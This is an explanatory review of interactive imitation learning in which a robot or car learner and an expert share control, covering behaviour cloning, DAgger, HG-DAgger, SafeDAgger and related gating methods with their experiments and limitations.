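# Interactive imitation learning in which the learner asks an expert to take over

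## Why would a learning robot hand control to an expert?

Imitation learning trains a robot or vehicle from examples of an expert doing the task. The expert is usually a person, but in many experiments it is a scripted controller or a stronger program. Training produces a policy, a function that takes sensor readings and returns an action. In interactive imitation learning, the expert continues to guide the learner as it practises after the first examples. Many interactive methods include a gate, a rule that determines at each moment whether the learner or the expert is in control.

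The simplest kind of imitation has a weakness that motivates adding a gate. A car learning to keep its lane illustrates this weakness well.

### Copying a driver

One way to teach a car to steer is to record a person driving for a few hours, pairing each image from a camera behind the windscreen with the steering angle the driver chose at that instant. A neural network can learn to predict the angle from the image. A training program adjusts the network's parameters to minimise the average squared difference between its angles and the driver's. Researchers call this method behaviour cloning, and the driver plays no part in it after the recording ends.

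This method works well despite its simplicity. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN network, from the late 1980s, steered a test vehicle along public roads (*A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, 2020). NVIDIA engineers reported in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) that less than a hundred hours of driving was enough to train a car for highways and residential roads, in sun and rain.

A competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, so nearly every recorded image shows the road from there. Suppose the network steers a little late on one bend and the car ends up 30 centimetres to the right. The camera's view is now rare in the data, so the next steering angle is a bit less accurate and the car is likely to drift further. By the time a wheel is on the verge, the recording has no examples of the situation, because the driver never went there.

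Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe this problem in terms of reachable states, the situations a policy can get into. The expert's set is small because the expert avoids trouble. An imperfect copy can reach more states, but its training data come only from the expert's set, so its behaviour outside that set is unpredictable. Newer kinds of policy still have this problem. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, attribute it to every variant of behaviour cloning they cover. They warn that a low prediction error on recorded data does not guarantee success once the robot's own actions determine what it sees next.

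Some partial remedies need no further help from the driver. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (2017) describes how NVIDIA's engineers shifted and rotated the recorded images as if the car had strayed, then attached a steering command that would bring it back to the centre. This suits lane keeping, where geometry gives the right correction. It is much less obvious how to fake the view and the correct response for a gripper that has half-closed on a wet cup. Another method, DART, disturbs the expert's actions during the demonstrations so that the expert's recoveries are recorded too. The data then cover a band around the expert's path, but as *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) notes, the learner is never in control while DART collects them.

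### How fast the errors grow

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the damage from mistakes in behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the length of the task. The following example, with made-up numbers, shows why.

Suppose a drive consists of T = 1,000 steering decisions, and a cloned policy errs once in 10,000 decisions (ε = 0.0001) as long as the car is somewhere the expert would have been. If errors didn't affect later decisions, the car would average Tε = 0.1 errors per drive, or one error in ten drives. In the worst case, the first error takes the car somewhere unfamiliar, and every later decision is wrong too. The chance of a first error during the drive is still just under 10%, but it comes on average about halfway through, and the 500 or so remaining decisions are then wrong as well. The expected number of errors per drive is therefore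 about 50, though the bound, T²ε, allows up to 100. Doubling the length of the drive roughly doubles both the chance of a first error and the number of decisions left after it, so the expected number of errors grows about fourfold.

This calculation is pessimistic, since a real car 30 centimetres off centre may well recover. But errors can be worse than this when actions are continuous, as steering angles are. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives cases in which the error grows exponentially with task length, even though the underlying system is stable.

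The quadratic growth arises because the policy trains on the states the expert visits but then drives through its own. If ε is instead the error rate on the states the learner reaches, the bound becomes uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert does all the driving afterwards. If the expert needs five steps to bring the car back, and each step adds as much cost as one error, u is 5 and the bound is 0.5 per drive, compared with 100 before. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the bound to 1.

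This advantage can disappear if a single wrong action is beyond repair, because u can then be as large as T. It can also shrink or disappear if the two values of ε differ. A low error rate may be harder to achieve in the learner's own states, which include bad situations that the expert never gets into.

### DAgger, step by step

Before a learner can train on the states it reaches itself, someone has to say what the right action would have been in each one. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) turned this into a procedure called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation).

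1. The expert drives, the system records images and steering angles, and behaviour cloning produces a first policy.
2. The car drives again under a mixture of the two. At each time step it executes the expert's action with probability β and the learner's action otherwise.
3. The expert supplies a label for every state the car visits, meaning the action the expert would take there, whichever of the two actions the car executed.
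4. The new pairs of state and label join all the earlier ones in a single dataset.
5. A new policy trains on the whole dataset, β goes down, and the procedure returns to step 2. After the last round, the policy that does best on a validation test is the one to keep.

The theory requires only that the average of β over the rounds shrinks towards zero. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest schedule, in which the expert controls the whole first round and the learner controls all the others, often works best. In their experiments with a Super Mario game, however, it did slightly worse than halving β each round. Mario covered an average distance of 2,980 per stage with the simplest schedule and 3,030 with halving, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. They suspect that under the simplest schedule, the early policies spent so long stuck against the same obstacles that the dataset filled with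 near-identical scenes. With halving, occasional expert actions got Mario moving again.

The other game was closer to lane keeping. A kart raced on a track floating in space and could fall off the edge. A simple linear controller set the steering five times a second, and a human expert supplied the labels. Behaviour cloning did not improve however many laps the expert recorded, because the laps were all much alike and none contained a recovery. DAgger collected one lap of about 1,000 labels per round, and its policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. The learner is very simple by present standards, but the experiment shows clearly that behaviour cloning failed because its data came from the wrong states rather than because it had too little data.

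### What this asks of a human expert

DAgger needs a label for every state the car visits, including long stretches of straight road where even a mediocre policy already steers as the driver would. Twenty rounds of the kart game require about 20,000 labels, or a little over an hour of unbroken steering at five labels a second. The Mario experiments used 5,000 labels a round for 20 rounds, which would take more than five and a half hours at the same rate, but their expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state and could keep labeling indefinitely. Zhang and Cho point out that a human operator tires quickly when labeling this way, which limits how many rounds anyone can run.

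Safety is the second difficulty, because a real car that leaves the track does not reappear in the middle of it as the kart does. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, object that DAgger puts a half-trained policy in partial or complete control of the vehicle during training. Raising β gives the expert more of the driving, but at β = 1 the method is behaviour cloning again, with the old problem of missing states. At intermediate values, the choice between expert and learner is made afresh at each time step, so the steering wheel responds to the driver only some of the time. This can feel like a lag in the controls, and people tend to over-correct for lag. Pilots can set an aircraft oscillating in much the same way. When Kelly and colleagues ran DAgger as a baseline, they started β at 0.85 and multiplied it by 0.85 after each round, so the learner supplied about one action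 in seven in the first round and more than half by the fifth.

The third difficulty is that people label badly when the vehicle does not carry out their actions. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012), a pilot labelled the flight of a small drone among trees by moving a joystick that had no effect on the drone. The pilot could easily choose left or right but found it hard to judge how sharply to turn without seeing the drone respond, so the researchers added a sliding line to the pilot's video as a partial substitute. The pilot also had to react to whatever the drone did next, so reaction time could delay the labels.

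Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tried to measure the effect in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student trained one policy by giving 60 demonstrations with a game controller. For a second policy, they gave 20 demonstrations, then watched half-speed videos of 40 of the robot's attempts and marked with a mouse what it should have done. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and the others about 40%. Five of the students also tried to reproduce the commands from their own demonstrations in the labelling interface. The correlation between their labels and the original commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for translation, where 1 would be a perfect match.

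This was a pilot study, and marking up a slowed video differs from steering along with a live car. The gap in success also has a second possible cause. The robot's own attempts led to tangled situations that needed more complicated corrections, and the policies trained on them had a larger error on held-out examples (3.4 millimetres in translation, against 2.1). Bad labels are probably part of the explanation, but the experiment doesn't show how large a part.

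The same researchers also found evidence against DAgger more generally. In 100 random grid worlds with a computed, perfect expert, labels on the learner's own states helped a linear learner a good deal but gave a more flexible learner no advantage. Current practice suggests that difficult physical tasks need more than plain demonstrations, even when demonstrations are plentiful and the learner is a very flexible modern network. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) takes a large pretrained model that turns images and instructions into robot actions and fine-tunes it on demonstrations. It then adds a round of human corrections, because small errors in finger contact or object position carry the robot out of the states it trained on.

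### What a gate is

In DAgger a coin toss decides who acts, with no regard to what the car is doing. A gate in the sense that matters here makes the choice depend on the situation. Following the notation of Kelly and colleagues, let $x_t$ be the full state at time $t$, $o_t$ the part of it that the learner's sensors pick up, $\pi_H$ the expert's policy and $\pi_N$ the learner's. The gate is a function $g$ whose value is either 0 or 1, and the combined system executes

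$$\pi(x_t) = g(x_t)\,\pi_H(x_t) + (1 - g(x_t))\,\pi_N(o_t).$$

The expert drives when $g = 1$ and the learner drives when $g = 0$. Because $g$ is always 0 or 1, the formula selects one of the two actions rather than blending them. DAgger fits the same form, with $g$ set to 1 at random with probability β. The difference between $x_t$ and $o_t$ also matters, because a driver may hear a siren or recognise a hesitant cyclist when the learner has only camera pixels. A gate that runs as software on the car usually has to work from the car's own sensors.

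Asking the expert for a label is different from handing over control. A label is the expert's action for one state, stored as a training example, and the car may take a different action in that state. An intervention is an unbroken stretch of expert control, in which the car does what the expert commands. DAgger with β = 0 collects a label for every state without any interventions. In HG-DAgger, where a human watches and decides when to take the wheel, all the new labels come from interventions. A car already in service might also hand over control only for safety, without anyone recording training data.

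When the expert takes over, the car responds to their actions, which should improve the labels, and the half-trained policy is kept out of the worst situations. But the expert's driving also determines which states come next. A few seconds after a takeover, the car is back in the middle of the lane, and from then on the labels cover only states the expert would have reached anyway. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) raises this problem with long takeovers, while acknowledging that methods in which humans decide when to intervene tend to do well in experiments. Early takeovers can also leave a gap in the data. If the expert always steps in when the car is half a metre off centre, the data contain no recoveries from a full metre, which the finished policy may need.

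Labelling human interventions is more complicated when a policy plans several actions at once. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) marks each time step 1 if a human was intervening and 0 if not, and counts a sequence of actions as fully labelled only if every step in it is marked 1. With sequences of 10 actions, a 25-step intervention yields 16 fully labelled sequences, but an 8-step intervention yields none, despite the human's effort.

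People who take control of a robot also don't reliably choose better actions than the robot. In the user study in *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote robot control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and the researchers scored each correction against a near-optimal reference. The human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, although a single-step score may undervalue a takeover whose benefit comes several steps later.

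### What a gate can look at

The most direct signal is action discrepancy, the distance between the learner's action and the expert's in the same state. Measuring it requires the expert's action, which the gate is meant to avoid requesting, so Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger trains a second network to predict whether the discrepancy would exceed a threshold. Novelty is how far the current state is from anything in the training data. A common way to estimate it is to train several copies of the policy separately and measure how much their proposed actions differ. Risk is the estimated chance that the learner will fail at the task from the current state.

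Novelty, risk and the discrepancy between the policy's and the driver's actions do not always rise together. A wide, empty road with unusual paint is novel but nearly harmless. When a lorry edges into a familiar lane, the risk is high but the novelty estimate may be low. If the driver would keep to the left side of a broad lane and the policy to the right, the discrepancy is large even though nothing is wrong. ThriftyDAgger, a later method, requests help when either novelty or risk is high, so its usefulness depends on the accuracy of both estimates, as Gao and colleagues observe.

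The remaining option is to rely on a person's judgement. A human watching the car can draw on everything in view and needs no formula for danger, but must watch all the time. Kelly and colleagues concede that their human-gated method does not suit tasks where the expert cannot spot an unsafe situation and react to it quickly.

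## Should the human or the robot decide when to switch control?

In HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger), the standard human-gated method, an expert watches the robot and decides when to switch control. Kelly and colleagues designed it on the assumption that people give better labels when they have sole control for a while. In a robot-gated method, the learner's own monitor determines when to request the expert.

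### How HG-DAgger works

Kelly and colleagues call the states that the expert considers safe the permitted set, $\mathcal{P}$. The expert takes over when the car leaves it, so the gate from the previous section becomes

$$g(x_t) = \mathbb{1}[x_t \notin \mathcal{P}],$$

which equals 1 when the current state is outside the permitted set and 0 when it is inside. Nobody writes $\mathcal{P}$ down. It exists only in the expert's judgement, so two experts may have different permitted sets, and a tired expert may have a different one from a fresh expert.

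Training otherwise keeps DAgger's rounds, which the paper calls epochs, starting from a behaviour-cloned policy and retraining on all the data after each one. Within a round, the expert brings the car back to a safe and stable position after each takeover and then returns control. Only these recoveries add labels, so the new data from round $i$ are

$$\mathcal{D}_i = \{(o_t, \pi_H(x_t)) \mid g(x_t) = 1\}.$$

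The expert has full control while providing both the first batch of labels, which shows normal driving, and the later ones, which show recoveries. The system also logs the policy's uncertainty at each takeover, and Kelly and colleagues use these logs to derive a threshold that a future robot gate could use.

### The driving study

In the test task, the learner had to drive along a two-lane, one-way road, weaving between stationary cars placed about every 30 metres, each in a random lane. It received seven measurements, including its speed, heading and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane, and set the steering angle and speed. This is a much easier perception problem than driving from camera images.

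Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and behaviour cloning. All three started from a policy trained on 10,000 expert labels, then collected 2,000 more in each of five epochs, except that HG-DAgger collected fewer in its last epoch because the expert seldom had to take over by then.

In simulation, every policy drove the same eight obstacle layouts. HG-DAgger's road departures and collisions per metre fell faster and more steadily than those of the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in the later epochs. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the driver's labels got worse as the learner supplied more of the actions and the steering felt less responsive. This suspected explanation fits the labelling difficulties that Laskey and colleagues measured.

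The second part of the study used a real MG-GS car with simulated obstacles. A safety driver sat in the car while another person, who could see the simulated road, drove with an extra steering wheel and pedals. Turning this wheel took control from the learner, and pressing a button gave it back. Each finished policy then drove five layouts. The behaviour-cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and stayed on the road.

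The published rates imply that the behaviour-cloning and DAgger policies each drove only about a kilometre. Even if HG-DAgger's true departure rate were one per kilometre, the same as DAgger's, it would have more than a one in three chance of completing a kilometre without a departure. So the car tests provide almost no evidence about whether HG-DAgger beats DAgger. Behaviour cloning's six departures are harder to attribute to chance, unless several came from the same bad stretch. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the car data are too limited for statistical significance, and they don't say how many experts supplied the labels.

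The comparison also controls for the number of labels but not for the expert's time. If the learner does nine-tenths of the driving, 2,000 labels require 20,000 time steps of the expert's attention with HG-DAgger but only 2,000 with DAgger. HG-DAgger could easily do better than DAgger with the same number of labels but worse with the same amount of expert time.

### What the human sees, and what watching costs

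The main argument for human gating is that the expert notices things the learner's monitor misses. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) give two examples from a driving simulator in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*. In one, the car ahead suddenly turned right and the expert wanted to intervene, but a gate based on ensemble disagreement gave no warning. In the other, the same gate requested help on a curve that the learner was already handling well. Cai, Peng and Zhou chose these examples to motivate their own gate, so they don't show how often such mismatches happen.

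Drivers feel a lag when control keeps switching. Kelly and colleagues also warn that two controllers that are each stable alone can be unstable in combination if control passes between them at the wrong moments. An expert who chooses when to take over at least knows when the switch is coming. But the driving study compared HG-DAgger with DAgger, which chooses at random who has control at every time step. A robot gate that requests help twice in ten minutes is very different to work with, and the study provides no evidence against it.

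Human gating, however, requires the expert to watch constantly. Cai and colleagues tried to account for this by giving each method 2,000 time steps of the expert's involvement. For HG-DAgger they counted every step, since the expert was watching throughout, and for robot-gated methods they counted only the steps for which the robot called the expert. Within this limit, HG-DAgger collected about 900 labels. ThriftyDAgger collected 2,000, and its car drove for 9,500 steps in total.

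The extra labels made surprisingly little difference in the driving task. HG-DAgger's policy succeeded in 61% of test drives, compared with 60% for EnsembleDAgger, which gates on ensemble disagreement, and 58% for ThriftyDAgger. These differences are well within the variation between training runs. In a simple grid-navigation task, the two robot-gated methods did better, with success rates of 38% and 42%, compared with 20% for HG-DAgger.

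However, all the experts in these experiments were neural networks, and human gating was simulated by a fixed rule that intervened whenever the learner's and expert's actions differed by more than a set amount. Unlike a person, such an expert doesn't get bored or need time to understand a scene when called, but it also lacks the broader judgement that is supposed to justify human gating. The experiment therefore compares ways of allocating a limited amount of expert help and leaves out most of the human factors in both arrangements.

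People are often slow to intervene. The eight participants in *Q-OIL* tended to take over once the robot had stopped making progress. Waiting for this sign may be harmless with an arm above a table, but a car heading for a barrier shows no such sign. Every participant also took more steps, relative to the shortest possible route to the goal, when intervening than when demonstrating.

Rewinding the robot can help when an operator takes over late. The system in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* stores the last five seconds of the robot's state. When the operator sees an attempt going wrong, they pick a point within those five seconds and the robot returns to it, so the correction can begin before the error has grown. The control software then shifts from the robot's last command to the operator's over two seconds to avoid a jolt. Rewinding doesn't put back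 objects the robot has knocked over, and it isn't possible with a moving car.

People also differ in how much they intervene. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different amounts of experience each corrected a robot arm as it learned to hang up mugs. In the first round, one operator was in control 34.6% of the time and the other two about 16%. After three rounds, the cumulative shares had fallen to 19.9%, 14.7% and 11.8%. The first operator may have taken over earlier or needed longer to finish each correction. Either way, the amount and kind of training data depended on the operator.

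### Letting either side start

The idea of using both triggers is older than DAgger. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2014; first appeared in 2009) describes a learner that can request a demonstration and a teacher who can correct the learner unprompted.

The learner requests help when its state is far from every earlier example, or when it can't confidently choose between actions. It then pauses until help arrives, so the method won't work for the many real vehicles that can't pause. If the learner acts on its own and chooses badly, the expert can supply the action it should have taken. The system attaches this label to the state in which the learner made the choice, so the label is still correct if the expert reacts slowly. Supplying the right action afterwards is fairly easy with the three actions tested (stay in lane, move left, move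 right), but it would be much harder with an exact steering angle.

Chernova and Veloso compared five ways of choosing demonstrations in a simulated highway test. The learner's car travelled at a fixed 60 mph among slower traffic, and all five methods started from the same 300 examples.

| Who chose the demonstrations | Total demonstrations | Time steps in collision, final test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Teacher, guessing what would help | 1,300 | 2.7% |
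| Robot, with one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Robot, with several adjusted thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, correcting observed mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Robot requests and teacher corrections | 703 | 0% |

With robot requests alone, the learner became confident and stopped asking while it still clipped other cars when merging. Adding the teacher's corrections eliminated those last collisions. Corrections alone also eliminated collisions, with about 150 fewer demonstrations than the combined method, but the car crashed more often during training (278 times, compared with 188). The teacher also needed the simulation slowed from five frames a second to two to make accurate corrections.

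In the combined method, the robot requested 83% of all demonstrations, but the teacher initiated 73% of the last 100. This suggests that using both triggers does not free the teacher from watching. The teacher's attention mattered most near the end, when the robot had almost stopped asking. The only teacher was one of the authors, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other people. The basic problem probably does, because a learner can't request help with a mistake when it is confident that its action is correct.

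In Cai and colleagues' method, AIM, the expert decides when to intervene only during the first one or two drives. A second network learns from these interventions to score how likely the expert would be to override each action the learner proposes. From then on, the car requests help when the score is high, and the scores fall as the learner's actions come to match the expert's. AIM succeeded in 82% of test drives on the same 2,000-step allowance, close to the expert network's 84%. The result is impressive, but the fixed rule described above made the expert's decisions to intervene. A real person's decisions would be less consistent and so harder to predict.

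### Who watches the large models

Human gating remains common in 2026, including for vision-language-action models (VLAs), the large pretrained policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *DeMaVLA* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses human gating to teach a two-armed robot to fold laundry. The procedure is essentially HG-DAgger's, with an operator taking over when the robot gets into an unsafe, unstable or clearly poor state. Su, Zhu and colleagues use the falling rate of interventions to decide when to stop collecting data.

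The robot had to fold shirts, skirts, trousers and towels that started crumpled in a basket. DeMaVLA succeeded in 92.5% of trials and π0, an earlier VLA fine-tuned on the same tasks, in 76.3%, with 20 trials per garment for each model. We can't tell how much of this gain came from the corrections, because the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining. When Su and colleagues increased pretraining from 500 to 5,000 hours of robot data, success at folding shirts rose from 55% to 100%.

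Several groups have a person watch the robot and intervene during reinforcement learning, in which the policy also learns from whether its attempts succeed. In *ALOE* (2026), the person takes over when the robot is about to do something unsafe, such as dropping a phone. If the robot fails in some other way, the person resets the scene to how it was at the moment of failure and demonstrates how to finish. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a small policy to adjust its actions, with people intervening during training. The intervention rate was 12.2% for plugging in a phone charger, 17.0% for hanging up snack packets and 65.3% for aligning a piece of cloth. Letting the robot decide when to switch would save little watching time on tasks like the cloth alignment, where people intervene so often.

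Few of these pipelines let the robot ask the expert to take over, partly because gates for such large models take a lot of compute or data. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) points out that some gates need a second large model or repeated sampling of actions while the robot runs. Others need a trained failure detector and sometimes a set of labelled failures. If the expert has to label those failures, the gate uses up some of the expert time it was supposed to save.

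False alarms add to the burden of interventions. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates failure monitors for VLAs in simulation by replaying the same situation with and without an intervention. When an alarm makes the robot stop and start over, even a monitor that detects every failure is worthwhile only if its false-alarm rate is below about 3%, under the study's cost assumptions. A simple monitor of recent progress, tuned to a nominal 5% false-alarm rate, did worse than never intervening. An expert takeover that lets the robot continue from where it is should be less disruptive than a full reset, so a higher false-alarm rate is probably acceptable for requests to an expert.

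Another, more mundane explanation is that with one robot in a laboratory, somebody usually has to stand nearby anyway to reset the scene and press the emergency stop, so watching the robot takes little extra effort. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *BlenDAgger* that a few skilled operators, often the researchers themselves, typically provide the corrections. This convenience disappears when one person has to look after many robots.

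*HIL-UMI* (2026) describes HG-DAgger on a real robot as an inefficient way to collect data and removes the robot from the process. A person performs the task with a hand-held gripper while software compares each movement with what the policy would have done and triggers data collection when the two differ enough. The policy doesn't act during collection, so nobody has to take over from it. On a table-clearing task, this method outperformed HG-DAgger and took less time per recorded frame, though the learner no longer acted in states it had reached itself.

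### Tests with real users

Few studies have used real people to compare the two kinds of gate. ThriftyDAgger includes one such comparison, with HG-DAgger, and a later section on expert time covers the results. Cai and colleagues say they used simulated experts because human experiments take a long time and give very variable results.

Smith and colleagues show how much the results depend on the operator, although the human started every intervention in their study. They compared HG-DAgger with a method that blends the operator's command with the policy's throughout an intervention. The blended method gives the operator more control when the two commands conflict, when the policy is uncertain, or when the operator pushes harder. Two of the authors provided the corrections. The blended method put a can in a cupboard in 70% of trials, compared with 40% for HG-DAgger, and scooped almonds in 50%,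 compared with 15%, with 20 trials per result. The evidence on whether operators timed their takeovers differently was inconclusive, so the gain probably came from what happened during the interventions. This casts some doubt on HG-DAgger's assumption that full human control gives the best data.

Fourteen novices then tried both methods. Their HG-DAgger corrections reduced the almond-scooping policy to no full successes, and their blended corrections helped less than the authors' had. If the robot decided when to call these novices, it would get the same poor corrections, so better timing alone would not be enough.

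*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) comes closer to comparing a robot that asks for help with a human who watches for problems. Participants supervised a robot while also classifying objects, with no alerts, alerts based on a fixed threshold, or alerts from a learned policy. They reported significantly lower workload with the learned alerts than in either of the other conditions. The learned policy also sent fewer alerts, and overall task performance improved.

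Participants found alerts most useful when they were focused on the classification task. But they still decided when to step in mainly from what they could see, such as the robot stopping, slowing down or returning to areas it had already explored. The alerts made the robot easier to monitor, and it remains unclear how well participants would have done if they had ignored it until it alerted them.

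## Can the robot predict where it would disagree with the expert?

If a robot could predict when its action would differ from the expert's, it could ask the expert to take over only then, and nobody would need to watch it the rest of the time. SafeDAgger makes this prediction from the camera image with a classifier, without consulting the expert.

### How SafeDAgger works

Zhang and Cho define the action discrepancy as the squared difference between the learner's steering angle and the expert's. In the notation used earlier,

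$$d(x_t) = \|\pi_N(o_t) - \pi_H(x_t)\|^2.$$

A state counts as safe if $d(x_t)$ is no more than a threshold τ, and unsafe otherwise. "Safe" here means only that the two steering angles are close, because the discrepancy leaves out braking, which the learner also controls. A learner that steers straight but fails to brake for a queue of traffic can therefore have a discrepancy of zero.

The procedure modifies DAgger as follows.

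1. The expert drives and records two sets of examples. Behaviour cloning on the first set produces the initial policy.
2. The system compares the policy's angle with the expert's in every example from both sets and marks each one safe or unsafe. The classifier trains to predict these marks.
3. The car drives under what Zhang and Cho call the safe strategy. At each time step, the learner steers if the classifier's output is "safe", and the expert steers if it is "unsafe".
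4. The expert's labels for the unsafe states join the dataset. The system discards the states that the classifier marked safe.
5. The policy and the classifier both retrain, and the procedure returns to step 3.

The second set of examples is useful because a network usually makes smaller errors on examples it was trained on. A classifier trained only on the policy's own training examples would learn that the policy is rarely wrong.

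The classifier takes the output of the policy's last convolutional layer, which holds the features the policy has already extracted from the image, and passes it through two hidden layers of its own to get a probability that the state is safe. Reusing these features saves computation, but if they contain no information about a cyclist, for example, the classifier can't react to the cyclist.

Suppose the car is entering a right-hand bend. Steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and τ is 0.0025, the value Zhang and Cho used, which allows a difference of 0.05. The learner would steer 0.10 and the expert 0.17. The squared difference is 0.07² = 0.0049, so the state is unsafe. If the expert would have steered 0.14, the squared difference would be 0.0016 and the learner could keep driving. On the road, the system doesn't know what the expert would do, so it relies on the classifier.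 If the classifier gives a 30% probability that the state is safe, the expert takes over and steers 0.17, and that angle becomes a new label. If it wrongly gives 80%, the car steers 0.10 and nobody records a label.

The classifier's wrong answer in this example is also hard to correct, because new labels come only from states it marked unsafe. It gets evidence about its false alarms but none about the disagreements it missed.

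Zhang and Cho argue that predicting disagreement is easier than steering correctly because the classifier needs only a simple boundary, such as the one between a crowded road and an empty one, while the policy must produce an exact steering angle. The frames that their first classifier marked unsafe fit this idea, since they tended to show other cars or the start of a sharp curve. But such a classifier may detect difficult scenes in general and be poor at predicting whether the learner is about to get a particular one wrong.

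Zhang and Cho also say that SafeDAgger inherits much of DAgger's theoretical guarantee if τ rises gradually until every state counts as safe. The learner would then do all the driving, as in DAgger with β = 0. But DAgger's expert labels every visited state, while SafeDAgger as written labels only the unsafe ones, so at that point its expert would label nothing. The guarantee therefore seems to require dropping the selection step, which is what reduces the number of labels needed. Zhang and Cho kept τ fixed in their experiment.

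### The racing-simulator experiment

Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in TORCS, a car-racing simulator whose road surfaces they altered to look like multi-lane highways. They used seven tracks for training and three for testing. During data collection, 40 other cars were on the track. The learner received small colour images from a front-facing camera and chose an action 30 times a second.

The expert was a script that kept to its lane, overtook slower cars when a neighbouring lane was free, and braked when none was. It read its position, its heading and the distances to other cars directly from the simulator, whereas the learner worked from pixels.

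Zhang and Cho set τ to 0.0025 so that roughly a fifth of the initial training examples would count as unsafe, and 77.7% counted as safe. They then ran up to three iterations, which added 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 examples. For comparison, they let DAgger collect up to 390,000 labelled states in each iteration and picked 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 of them at random for training.

Each policy drove up to three laps of each test track, with and without traffic, and a run ended if the car left the road. The behaviour-cloned policy did badly alone but drove perfectly on these measures when the classifier could call the expert. The expert drove 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with it, well below the 22.3% of training examples that counted as unsafe. The test tracks may have been easier, or the classifier may have missed many small disagreements that did no harm.

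After three iterations, the SafeDAgger policy also drove perfectly without help, but it was tested on at most nine laps in each traffic condition, so rare failures could easily have gone unnoticed. It improved faster than the DAgger policy, and the classifier called the expert for a smaller share of the time as training went on.

Zhang and Cho report in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving*, the conference version of the paper, that DAgger made up to 39 times as many queries as SafeDAgger. That is the ratio for the last iteration (390,000 to 10,000), and for each of the first two it is at most 13. But DAgger then trained on only a small random sample of the labels it had collected. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that selected examples are more useful than the same number of random ones, but it doesn't show how DAgger would have done with all its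 labels. SafeDAgger also differs from DAgger in two ways, the expert's takeovers and the selection of examples, and no test separated their effects.

A human expert would save less time than the label counts suggest. At 30 frames a second, 30,000 labels amount to about 17 minutes of steering. But if the classifier called the expert for a tenth of the drive, collecting them would take nearly three hours, and the driver would have to be ready throughout. The classifier also makes a new decision at every frame, so it could hand over the wheel for only a thirtieth of a second, which the scripted expert could handle but a person couldn't.

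In one extra run, Zhang and Cho trained the classifier to predict the discrepancy one second in advance. They saw a similar trend but gave no figures. A human expert must have advance warning, because action may already be needed by the time the robot and expert disagree. But *TimelyDAgger* notes that later robot-gated methods have mostly focused on whether the expert is needed and have rarely examined the timing of a takeover as a separate factor.

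### Why disagreement is a poor measure of danger

Even with a perfect classifier, disagreements of the same size can have very different consequences. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) contrasts a gripper moving through free space with one trying to grasp an object. The expert might carry the gripper across an empty table two centimetres higher than the learner would, and either path would be fine. But when the fingers close around the handle of a cup, an error of five millimetres may knock it over. A gate that calls the expert only when the disagreement exceeds one centimetre would request help over the empty table but not during the grasp.

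In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) make the same argument about a vehicle near a wall. The closer the wall, the less the learner can safely deviate from the expert, so any single τ will be too strict in open space or too loose beside the wall. They tested the discrepancy rule in its ideal form, with the expert's true action available at every step, so classifier errors can't explain its failures.

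Menda and colleagues first tested the rule on a simulated inverted pendulum, which a controller has to balance upright. Its state consists of just an angle and a speed, so they could map every state in which the rule let the learner act. These included scattered regions far from any training data, where the learner's output matched the expert's by chance, and many of these regions were dangerous. A match in one state is little evidence of a match in the next. The rule also seldom let the learner move far from the expert's usual path, so the new data were hardly more informative than ordinary demonstrations.

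A learner can even agree with the expert because it has already failed. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, imagine a car learning to drive beside a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight, which is very easy to copy. A learner trained only to match the expert might therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

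Their remedy, AggreVaTe, measures the cost of an action. The learner drives until a random moment and tries an action, then the expert takes over and finishes the task while the system records the total cost from that moment on. An action that leads off the cliff gets a very high cost, however well the steering angles agree afterwards. The gate-builder needs this quantity, but it is hard to collect, since each run yields information about only one action and somebody has to let the car try it. AggreVaTe can also mislead a weak learner. If the expert can manage a narrow road between two cliffs, AggreVaTe may favour that road over a longer, safer one, even when the learner cannot stay on it.

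This weakness matters when reading later comparisons, because "SafeDAgger" doesn't always refer to the same gate. Menda and colleagues used the version with the expert's true action. *ASkDAgger* (2025) instead applied the gate to the value estimates of CLIPort, a robot-manipulation model, because Zhang and Cho had likened their classifier to a value function. LazyDAgger, covered in a later section, keeps the original classifier. A poor result for one version may not apply to the others.

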